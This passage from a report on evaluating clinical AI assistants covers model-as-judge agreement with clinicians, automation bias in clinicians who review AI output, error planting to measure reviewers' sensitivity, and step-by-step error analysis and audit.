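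The combined figure also hides a large difference between the two tasks:

| Compared with clinicians' ratings (ICC) | Clinical notes | Patients' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model jury | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| BERTScore | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Other clinicians | 0.46 | 0.52 |

On clinical notes, the jury did worse than ROUGE-L. The intervals are again wide, but the combined figure of 0.47 gives a hospital little reason to choose this jury for checking its notes.

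*Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports much higher agreement for summaries of patients' records. The judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, applied the PDSQI-9, a rating instrument that researchers had already validated with human raters. Its intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) with human evaluators was 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.85), and o3-mini took 22 seconds per evaluation. Models that reason step by step before answering agreed with the human evaluators more closely than other models did.

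The clearest contrary evidence comes from a study in Rwanda, *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*. It compared five model judges with six expert clinicians on answers to community health workers' questions, the same kind of material that Rutunda and colleagues studied. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, gave evaluations equivalent to the clinicians' on only 4 of 11 criteria, and combining judges into juries raised the total to 5. The judges did substantially worse on material in Kinyarwanda. According to Rouillard and colleagues, they also missed demographic biases that local doctors had spotted.

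Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient in the Rwandan study, but in Johannesburg it gave scores about a point lower than the specialists did. Strictness evidently depends on the prompt, the task and the clinicians as well as on the model. A calibration from one hospital could make scores less accurate at another, so an evaluator should fit a new one with local clinicians.

*MedCTA* (Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of assistants that use software tools to interpret scans, slides and reports. One clinician scored 144 attempts by four models, and the correlation with a model judge's scores was 0.62. However, this correlation was calculated from the four models' average scores rather than from 144 pairs of scores. With only four points, two unrelated sets of averages would show a correlation at least that high about one time in five. The averages also covered different numbers of tasks,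 107 for the judge and 36 for the clinician.

The correlation was 0.97 for whether the reasoning was faithful to the clinical evidence, but 0.40 for how well the model combined the available information and 0.33 for completeness. Automatic scores have trouble with omissions, which may explain the weak result on completeness, although four averages can't confirm this. The judge was also much stricter than the clinician. It gave GPT-5.4 an average of about 17 out of 100, while the clinician gave it 38. Ashraf and colleagues use their automated scores to diagnose weaknesses in models and say that the scores do not replace expert review.

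### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between studies comes from what the judge has to decide. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (2025) asked a judge to mark diagnoses as correct or incorrect, and compared its verdicts with the consensus of 12 senior physicians. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) asked a ten-model jury whether particular facts appeared in a clinical summary, and used the majority view of seven physicians as the reference. Both tasks leave much less room for opinion than scoring safety from 1 to 5.

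In *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), when simpler software couldn't settle a model's free-text answer, GPT-5-mini decided which of several listed diagnoses it matched, without knowing which one was correct. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of these decisions and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 80.7% of their ratings. They confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, but found that it rarely missed a valid one. A judge that accepts too many matches would make the models under test look more accurate than they are.

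| Study | What the judge decided | Judge and clinicians | Clinicians with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* | Diagnosis correct or incorrect | 100% agreement | 92.7% agreement |
| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* | Fact present or absent | Kappa 0.81 | Kappa 0.67 |
| Fang and colleagues | Which listed diagnosis matches | Kappa 0.72 | Kappa 0.75 |
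| Bedi and colleagues | Quality of notes and answers | ICC 0.47 | ICC 0.43 |
| Rouillard and colleagues | Accuracy of a diagnosis, 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.44 | Weighted kappa 0.41 |
| Rouillard and colleagues | Patient safety, 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.33 | Weighted kappa 0.32 |

In the first two rows, the last column compares individual physicians with the group's verdict. Model judges agree well with clinicians on tasks where clinicians agree well with one another, and poorly where they don't. A kappa of 0.33 may therefore be due more to the difficulty of scoring safety than to the jury. A kappa of 0.81 for spotting facts in a summary doesn't justify trusting the same jury to assess a treatment plan.

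These figures don't reflect the added difficulty of language and local knowledge. A model judge can't learn from a general guideline whether advice suits a Rwandan village without a pharmacy. It may also be less able to understand an answer in Kinyarwanda, and then its medical knowledge would be of little use.

Studies also measure agreement differently. If a model judge scored every answer one point below a clinician, their rank correlation would be perfect, but they would never give the same score. The judge would pick the same best assistant as the clinician, but a hospital that used it to accept only answers scoring 4 or more would reject those the clinician had scored 4. Bedi and colleagues put each rater's scores on a common scale before calculating the ICC, which removes differences in strictness. Collaco and colleagues required the same category, so these differences lower their kappa.

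### What clinicians should still read

These results support having models score every output while clinicians read the ones the models flag, plus a random sample of the rest. VALID used its jury this way to look for mistakes by ward doctors. The jury scored the models' diagnoses against the ward's diagnosis, so a low safety score meant that most models disagreed with the ward. The specialist panel also disagreed with the ward more often when the score was lower.

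In Collaco and colleagues' study, the model judge marked 372 of the 1,285 answers as incorrect. Physicians who read just those would have read only 29% of the answers and found 322 of the 357 (90%) marked incorrect in the full review. The other 35 were among the 913 answers that the judge passed.

Physicians who read only the flagged answers can't tell whether the unread ones include 35 bad answers or 350. Reading a random sample of the unread answers gives an estimate. If 35 of the 913 were bad, physicians who read 100 at random would find about four bad answers on average, and the chance of finding none would be only about 2%. Flagging answers on which jurors disagree would help, but it can't replace the sample, because jurors often make the same mistake.

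The sample is also needed to describe ordinary performance, since flagged outputs are unusually bad. In Collaco and colleagues' data, 87% of the flagged answers were incorrect, compared with 28% of all answers. The VALID team selected 161 of its 300 cases for disagreement and drew the other 139 largely at random. The ward doctors' diagnoses averaged 2.39 out of 5 in the selected group and 2.63 in the random group, so reporting only the selected cases would have understated the doctors' performance.

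A small sample can easily miss rare errors. If a share *p* of the passed outputs is dangerous, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so even if a sample of 100 contains no dangerous outputs, about 3% of all passed outputs could still be dangerous. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 at the same 5% threshold would take a sample of about 3,000 with no dangerous outputs. An evaluator can make better use of clinicians' time by sampling more heavily where a missed error would do the most harm or where the judge is known to be weak, such as drug doses or answers in Kinyarwanda. The overall estimate must then give those outputs less weight, or it will overstate how common errors are.

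Clinicians should receive the flagged and random outputs mixed together, without the judge's verdicts, so that automation bias doesn't lead them to repeat the judge's mistakes. The hospital can then use their scores to recalibrate the judge whenever the assistant, the judge or the patient population changes. Where a judge has not matched local clinicians on a criterion, as with 7 of the 11 in Rwanda, it can't be trusted to flag failures of that kind. Clinicians would have to score that criterion themselves, on a random sample if there are too many outputs to read.

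## How often clinicians miss the errors

Asking clinicians to read the flagged outputs and a random sample of the rest works only if they notice the mistakes. In several experiments, clinicians missed most of the errors. But most of those clinicians were using AI to complete a task rather than evaluating it.

### Using an assistant and scoring one

Suppose an emergency doctor asks the assistant about the invented 62-year-old with the suspected clot while other patients are waiting. She wants to know what to do next, and the D-dimer test in the assistant's plan is so routine that she may order it without questioning it. An evaluator reading the same plan has more time, expects to find faults, and has a rubric that covers this one, the failure to send the patient straight to a scan.

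Clinicians using an assistant and evaluators share some weaknesses. Neither can recognise a wrong blood pressure target without knowing or looking up the right one, and either may trust an answer because it is written confidently. Evaluators can also be hasty, like the EquityMedQA raters who spent about a minute on a typical item. Low detection rates among clinicians using an assistant are therefore a good reason to test evaluators, but they don't show how many errors evaluators miss.

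An evaluator who misses an error can also do more harm than a doctor who misses one, because the miss raises the score of a product that may later be used to advise thousands of people. The doctor's miss affects one patient, and she may correct it when she examines his leg.

### How many errors clinicians catch

The lowest detection rate comes from a study that *npj Digital Medicine* published in September 2026. According to *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), junior clinicians in simulated encounters caught 15.8% of the hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o, and 13% of the clinicians caught none. They did no better when the stakes were higher, so reminding clinicians to take care with serious cases would probably help little by itself. Ashoo cautions that the result doesn't extend to experienced physicians.

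Practising doctors caught more errors in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, but still a minority. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. For each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with it properly, according to epocrates, and 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Some physicians must therefore have edited a draft and left the error in. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe, which is a reason not to use doctors' general impressions of an assistant as a safety measure.

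How often clinicians miss an error depends heavily on its type. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at a children's emergency department in which a language model drafted discharge documents for 58 patients. The errors were the model's own. Clinicians removed 18 of 22 statements that the record did not support, but corrected only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly. Wrong expansions are harder to notice because they look like ordinary medical language, whereas an unsupported statement stands out to someone who knows the patient. Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies left in the final records as seriously consequential, so the misses were less dangerous than their number suggests. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but Yesil points out that the number of edits does not measure the errors they missed.

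The general practice trainees in *Integrating AI into clinical education* (2025) had a task closer to an evaluator's. GPT-4o answered 386 questions from a Chinese exam for general practitioners, and senior doctors found that the answer or its explanation was wrong in 87 responses. Trainees at four centres then marked a selection of responses, half of them wrong, as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The researchers analysed 137 of the 142 questionnaires they collected.

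The typical trainee accepted 86% of the correct responses and 74% of the wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 55%, while a trainee who accepted everything would have scored 50%. The study also reports d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general tendency to say yes:

d′ = z(share of correct responses accepted) − z(share of wrong responses accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means no ability to tell correct responses from wrong ones. The trainees averaged 0.39. Under the usual assumptions, someone with that score would pick the correct response about 61% of the time when shown one correct and one wrong response side by side.

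The trainees were about 26 years old on average. They worked in groups so that they couldn't look anything up, and they had no reference answers. Experienced evaluators with a rubric should do better. But the trainees' only task was to judge the responses, and they still accepted most of the wrong ones.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), physicians checking clinical notes for errors consistently flagged subtle contradictions that language models often overlooked, and they rarely misidentified the sentence containing the error. Clinical notes may be easier to check than an assistant's advice, because the evidence against a wrong statement is often elsewhere in the same note.

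### When wrong advice changes the diagnosis

Other experiments measure automation bias by its effect on the clinician's own diagnosis. In an early one, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues used a model that assessed chest X-rays. The Hospitalist reports that hospital clinicians in 13 American states each viewed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure. Of the 457 clinicians, 226 also saw explanations of the model's predictions.

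PSL Hub's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above their unaided baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, but fell 11.3 points below it when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model. Explanations showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

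Experience offers clinicians some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. They believed the suggested categories came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

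| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI that included critical evaluation of its output. *NEJM AI* published the trial in April 2026, and the preprint is titled *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. Half the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

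Accounts of the trial quote two different pairs of scores, because it had two outcomes:

| Outcome | Original advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score (primary) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct (secondary) | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

Three physicians assigned the reasoning score without knowing which group they were marking. The score covered the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps.

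Both scores average over all six cases, including the three unaltered ones, so they understate the effect of the errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the unaltered cases, its top diagnosis was correct in only about 62% of the altered ones. The effect on physicians who read the bad advice may be larger still, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

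However, the trial had no group working without AI. Physicians in the second group received misleading advice on three cases, but they also did not get the good advice that the first group had. The trial can't separate these two effects, whereas Jabbour and colleagues could, because they measured accuracy without AI.

The study also cannot show whether the course helped. Ashoo writes that AI training made no difference to automation bias, but *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) notes that every participant took the course. The result shows only that physicians were still susceptible to automation bias after 20 hours of training.

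A physician may give the same wrong diagnosis as an assistant without having copied it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) studied 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and simulated patients. The assistant ran in the background even when the doctor couldn't see it. When it was wrong, doctors gave the same diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't.

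The 17-point difference is not statistically significant, though the study may have been too small to detect a real effect. Even if the difference is real, about two-thirds of the matches would have occurred without the assistant. Experiments that count every match as automation bias will overstate that bias, especially in difficult cases like these. The assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included a correct one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

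### Why convincing errors get through

Language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. One case in the Qazi trial described a 55-year-old woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease of the nerve-muscle junction. The altered advice suggested ALS, a fatal disease of the nerve cells, and cited an electromyogram result that was not in the case. A physician could have caught the error by looking for that result in the case notes. But a specific test result makes a diagnosis sound well supported, so it may discourage physicians from checking.

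Explanations can make AI errors harder to catch. In a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation (*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Students may be easier to mislead than doctors, but explanations also gave little protection to the clinicians in Jabbour's study.

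Clinicians also miss errors because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Once the doctor has read "pulmonary embolism, start with a D-dimer", she may look for facts that fit the plan and stop looking for what it lacks. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes following incorrect advice from failing to act because the software gave no prompt. Forgetting to ask the invented man about bleeding would be an example of failing to act. Studies that plant wrong diagnoses mostly test whether clinicians follow incorrect advice, so they may understate how often clinicians miss errors in management plans.

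According to the same paper, heavy workload, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely. The Qazi trial allowed an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, which is more than many doctors have for a whole appointment. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, adds that people defer more to software as its output becomes harder to check.

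Answers that combine several sources are particularly hard to check. Ashoo divides the checking into three steps: confirming that the sources exist and contain what the answer claims, judging whether the model interpreted them correctly, and deciding whether its conclusion follows from them and suits the patient. For the invented man, the assistant might cite a real trial showing that a normal D-dimer safely rules out a clot. The citation would pass the first step. The doctor would then have to notice at the second step that the trial enrolled only patients who were unlikely to have a clot, and work out at the third that the man's recent operation, swollen leg and fast pulse put him outside that group.

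By then the clinician has done most of the reasoning herself, and Ashoo asks how much work the assistant has saved her. An evaluator can justify the effort more easily, because one careful check may inform a decision about thousands of future patients. But checking that carefully takes far longer than a minute per answer.

### The legal risk of disagreeing

A doctor who spots an error may still hesitate to overrule the assistant because of the legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock-jury experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. In one case, a radiologist saw no bleeding on a brain scan and the patient suffered permanent damage. When the AI had flagged a bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient. In a second case, a radiologist missed a fatal lung cancer. When the AI had flagged the cancer, 78.7%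 sided with the patient. Both shares were lower when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

In both cases the AI was right and the doctor was wrong, so the experiments don't show that jurors punish doctors for correctly overruling a machine. But a doctor has to decide before knowing who is right, so ordering another scan may seem safer than disagreeing with the AI. Bernstein warns that this could lead to unnecessary tests. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned the AI's error rate, so doctors have an interest in evaluations that publish error rates. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

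This legal pressure mostly affects clinicians who are using an assistant, because those who score stored outputs have no patient who might sue. It makes acceptance rates from live use hard to interpret, since a hospital that counts how often doctors follow the assistant can't tell agreement from legal caution. The hospital should ask a separate panel whether the advice was right.

### Diagnosing first, checking sources and adding readers

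The most common advice to clinicians is to make their own diagnosis before looking at the assistant's. Bihorac describes several tests of this, and none shows a clear benefit for accuracy. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 American physicians averaged 85% on a reasoning score when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, but the difference was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy.

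Physicians' diagnoses can also influence the AI's. In the Everett trial, the AI's answer included all three of a physician's diagnoses in 48% of the exchanges analysed when it had already seen them, but in only 3% when it answered first. A physician who wants an independent second opinion should therefore diagnose first but withhold that diagnosis from the AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology give an answer, then let them revise it after seeing one from CORA, an assistant that cites its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But physicians gave up the correct answer in 17 of the 48 instances where they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

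When evaluators write down their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, they also leave a record of when the output changed their minds, so somebody else can check whether the change was justified. Brodeur and colleagues' judges left this kind of record.

Chanda and colleagues also tested source checking. Before revising an answer, each physician rated whether CORA's citations supported its answer, whether or not the physician believed it.

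| Physician's view of the citations | Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians were much more willing to change their minds when a citation seemed to support CORA, whether or not CORA was right. The second column of results comes from only 48 decisions. Physicians also weren't randomly assigned to supportive citations, and those who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to read the sources as supporting CORA. So the table doesn't prove that citations caused them to abandon correct answers.

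Checking sources is still useful. When most of the physicians rating a question found a supporting citation, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% otherwise. Evaluators can treat a missing or irrelevant source as a reason to check an answer more closely, but they should score whether sources support an answer separately from whether it is correct.

Adding a second reader helps less than expected because a plausible error tends to fool several people. The Spanish physicians who couldn't see the assistant's wrong suggestion still arrived at it in nearly two-fifths of cases, so a second physician might well have approved it. A pharmacist or a specialist is more likely than a colleague with the same training to catch what the first reader missed. The second reader should also work without seeing the first reader's verdict.

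### Planting errors to test reviewers

Unlike these safeguards, planted errors can show how many errors a particular reviewer misses. The evaluator takes outputs that specialists have carefully checked, inserts a known error into some of them, and mixes the altered and unaltered outputs into the reviewer's normal workload. The reviewer's sensitivity is the share of altered outputs they flag. The evaluator also needs the false-flag rate, which is the share of unaltered outputs the reviewer flags.

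These two figures can correct the reviewer's estimate of how often the assistant goes wrong:

true share of faulty outputs = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (sensitivity − false-flag rate)

Suppose a reviewer flags 8% of an assistant's ordinary outputs, catches half of the planted errors and wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs. The corrected estimate of the assistant's error rate is (0.08 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02), or 12.5%. A hospital that relied on the raw 8% would underestimate the error rate by more than a third.

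Small tests give only rough estimates of a reviewer's sensitivity. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the estimate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. A test of this size can identify someone who misses nearly everything, but it can't reliably rank two competent reviewers. Pooling results across the panel gives a more stable correction for missed errors.

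The formula also works only if reviewers catch planted errors as often as natural ones. In the discharge trial, a test of only unsupported statements would have put clinicians' sensitivity at 82%, and a test of only wrong abbreviations would have put it at 27%. Evaluators should therefore plant the kinds of error the assistant makes, in similar proportions, and report sensitivity for each kind. They should include omissions, for example by deleting a question about bleeding from an otherwise sound plan.

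Reviewers who know they are being tested may check more carefully than usual. Spreading a few planted errors over months of ordinary review reduces this effect better than a single announced exam. The altered outputs should stay in the evaluation, where nobody will act on them, because a missed error in a live clinic could reach a patient.

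## Error analysis and audit, step by step

Error analysis means sorting an assistant's individual failures by type, severity and cause so that someone can fix them. Catching an error in one output doesn't make the assistant safer, because the same fault can recur in later answers. In each cycle of analysis, clinicians and engineers draw a sample of outputs, mark and classify the errors, trace the important ones to a cause, change one thing, and test again on old and new cases.

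### One error through the cycle

Suppose a hospital's assistant searches the local guidelines before it answers. Reviewers draw 300 of last month's outputs at random, and one is the plan for the invented 62-year-old with the suspected clot. Two emergency physicians read the plan separately, and both mark the D-dimer test as the wrong first step. One rates the error minor, because a positive result would still lead to a scan. The other rates it major, because doctors could send him home with a clot after a normal result. A senior colleague agrees that it is major.

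An engineer then looks for the cause by replaying the case with one change at a time. The engineer runs each version ten times because a language model's answer to the same question can vary from one run to the next.

| Change in the replay | Plans that go straight to the scan |
|---|---|
| None | 1 of 10 |
| Data: adds the nurse's notes | 1 of 10 |
| Prompt: asks first how likely a clot is | 3 of 10 |
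| Retrieval: supplies the whole guideline page | 10 of 10 |
| Model: uses a newer one with the same excerpt | 2 of 10 |

The first step in the guideline excerpt was a D-dimer, but the preceding sentence, which limited the test to patients unlikely to have a clot, was in a different excerpt. Someone who saw only the plan might have blamed the model and paid for a newer one, with little benefit. The engineer also checks the interface, in case the screen cut off part of the plan, and finds nothing wrong.

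The team makes the search tool return whole pages and changes nothing else. It then reruns 12 stored cases with the same fault and 200 that the assistant had handled well, and adds 100 new cases to check whether the fix also works for patients the team hasn't studied. The assistant now gets 11 of the 12 right. But it has much more text to process, and in 6 of the 200 cases its plan now omits a warning about kidney function. The team would have missed this if it had retested only the old failures. It tries a narrower change, which keeps each recommendation in the same excerpt as its conditions, and repeats the tests.

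### Drawing the sample

If the reviewers find no severe error in their 300 outputs, the true rate could still be about 1%. Under the rule of three, the upper limit is 3 divided by the sample size. At a rate of 1%, an assistant that answers 50,000 questions a year would make 500 severe errors.

The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every severe error. If they catch only half, a clean sample of 300 provides no more evidence than a clean sample of 150 read perfectly, and the limit rises to 2%.

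Even a sample that contains severe errors gives only a rough estimate of how common they are. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, two models and a group of physicians wrote ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Reviewers found a high potential for harm in 8 of DeepSeek's 256 records, 5 of ChatGPT's and 2 of the physicians'. The 95% confidence interval is about 1.4% to 6.1% for DeepSeek and 0.1% to 2.8% for the physicians, so the true gap could be large or very small. Physicians are the usual alternative to an assistant, and they also make severe errors.

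Reviewers can find more errors by concentrating on outputs where errors are likely. Suppose the assistant produces 10,000 outputs a month, and those that mention a drug dose are much riskier than the rest:

| Outputs | Number | Severe errors among them | Number reviewed | Severe errors expected in the review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drug dose | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 200 | 10 |
| Without one | 9,000 | 18 (0.2%) | 100 | 0.2 |

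A random sample of 300 would contain about two severe errors, whereas this one should contain about ten, which gives the team far more to learn from. But ten in 300 is 3.4% before rounding, five times the true rate of 0.68%. To recover the true rate, the team has to weight each group's rate by that group's share of all outputs:

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 0.2% = 0.68%

The reviewers would usually find no errors in the 100 outputs without a dose, but by the rule of three, the error rate among such outputs could still be as high as 3%. A team that wants to find errors to fix should read mostly risky outputs. If it also wants a reliable overall error rate, it has to read many more of the ordinary ones.

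In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs that had all triggered a red alert. The assistant raised these alerts when it classed something in a clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. The panel rated 31 outputs somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. The combined rate of 4.2% applies only to red alerts.

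### Marking and classifying errors

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes the cycle in unusual detail. The researchers built CREOLA, a platform on which doctors mark errors in language model output. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, whose note-writing prompts they were testing. The study concerns clinical notes, not diagnosis. GPT-4 wrote the notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, so reviewers could check every statement against the transcript. Reviewers of a diagnostic assistant have no such record of the right answer.

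The team ran 18 configurations on 25 consultations each and recruited 50 doctors to check the resulting notes. The doctors first took a short course and had to pass a questionnaire, and they earned £5 per note. Two doctors checked each note. They marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and minor otherwise. A clinician with more than 20 years' experience settled disagreements.

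| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to harm patients. That is true of a single error, but the notes contained more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A team that tackled hallucinations first because 44% of them were major would leave most of the major errors in place. Neither overall rate describes a finished product, because the 18 configurations include versions the researchers rejected and one in which clinicians wrote the notes.

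The doctors also sorted hallucinations into four types. Fabrications (43%) were statements with no basis in the transcript, and negations (30%) denied a relevant fact, such as "no leg swelling" for the invented man. Contextual errors (17%) mixed up unrelated topics, and causality errors (10%) gave a cause nobody had mentioned. An evaluator of diagnostic assistants also needs categories such as wrong dose or under-triage, and could start from the 13 types that Farrow and colleagues planted.

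The team also graded major errors using a method from medical device safety that combines the severity of the possible harm with the likelihood of the error. Harm has five levels. The lowest includes a minor injury from which one patient soon recovers, and the highest includes the deaths of several patients. One patient's death counts as "major", a stricter use of the word than in the first grading. Likelihood runs from very low (under 1%) to very high (over 90%). This second grading ranks what to fix first, whereas NOHARM's harm weights produce a score for comparing models.

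The likelihood grades are uncertain with only 25 notes per configuration. If an error never appears in 25 notes, its true rate could still be as high as 11%, which is in the "medium" band.

### Changing one thing and testing again

Asgari and colleagues reused the same consultations and aimed to change one setting at a time, so that they could attribute any difference to that change. Having the model extract single facts from the transcript before writing the note made the notes much worse, even though this step sounds like a safeguard.

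| Errors in 25 notes | Structured prompt | Facts extracted first | Revised structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 25 | 1 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 47 | 10 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 188 | 74 |

The team dropped the extraction step. The revised prompt did better than the original, but it's unclear why, because it differed in several ways. It had a new template, told the model to record important negative findings, and no longer warned that every decision was "life or death". The fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be luck. If two prompts are equally prone to an error, five errors will split 4–1 or 5–0 between them more than a third of the time. The fall in omissions is harder to explain by chance.

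A separate series of four prompts, which made the model fill in a fixed structure, cut major omissions from 61 to 0. But the team had refined these prompts on the same 25 consultations, so the model would probably make some major omissions on new ones.

Asgari and colleagues also compare their best versions with an earlier study in which doctors' notes averaged one error and four omissions. The revised prompt produced 10 major omissions in 25 notes, but including minor ones there were 84, or 3.4 per note, which is much closer to the doctors' four. Notes that clinicians wrote for the same project had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions.

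### From single errors to failure modes

CREOLA counts errors sentence by sentence, but an assistant can also fail repeatedly with one kind of patient. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, call this a failure mode, a tendency to malfunction under certain conditions. They wrote their template before ChatGPT existed, with examples mostly from medical imaging. It has five stages:

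| Stage | What the auditors do | For the invented man's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Define the intended use, the intended benefit and events that must never happen | Advising emergency doctors on breathless adults |
| Mapping | Trace the clinical pathway and rank what could go wrong | A normal D-dimer sends a patient home with a clot |
| Artifact collection | Gather the data, the model's documentation and earlier evaluations | The prompt, the guideline excerpts and the stored outputs |
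| Testing | Study known errors, compare subgroups and try to provoke failures | Compare patients who have and haven't had recent surgery |
| Reflection | Choose remedies, report the findings and plan the next audit | Fix the search tool, or stop using the assistant for suspected clots |

Auditors rank the risks by combining scores for how severe a failure is, how often it happens and how easily staff would detect it. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the resulting number as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for it, because the scores are subjective.

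Liu and colleagues' main example is software that detects hip fractures on X-rays. It was wrong in 2.5% of cases overall. When the auditors looked through the errors, they noticed many hips with abnormal bones or joints, so they labelled all such hips in the data. The error rate in that group was 50%. Because a pattern found this way may be a coincidence, Liu and colleagues advise confirming it in a large enough sample.

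They also count a correct output as an error if it clearly came from a flawed process. For example, one program that looked for collapsed lungs scored 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 for those who did not, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It had learned to recognise the drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so it worked less well for the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

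Language models change several parts of this template. Liu and colleagues assume that hospitals cannot modify the software, but a hospital may now control the assistant's prompt and the documents it searches, which would let it fix some faults itself. If the developer replaces the underlying model, every earlier result needs rechecking. A written management plan also has no threshold that developers can move to trade missed cases for false alarms, as they can with image classifiers.

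The user's own words can also cause errors. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested 21 variants of eight models on 61 published cases. Adding an expert's reasoning to the prompt made all 21 more likely to include the correct diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Misleading reasoning made 14 of them significantly less likely to include it. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure recovered the lost accuracy in the three models where this was tested. An auditor therefore needs the whole conversation, and the best fix may be an interface that asks doctors how confident they are.

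The type of error can point to a remedy. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an audit of a live system, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics. They found hallucinations in 50, most often a wrongly expanded acronym or drug name. A list of local abbreviations might prevent many of these with little effort. They also found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A better model might make fewer harmful recommendations, but the clinics would also have to find out why clinicians kept more than half of them.

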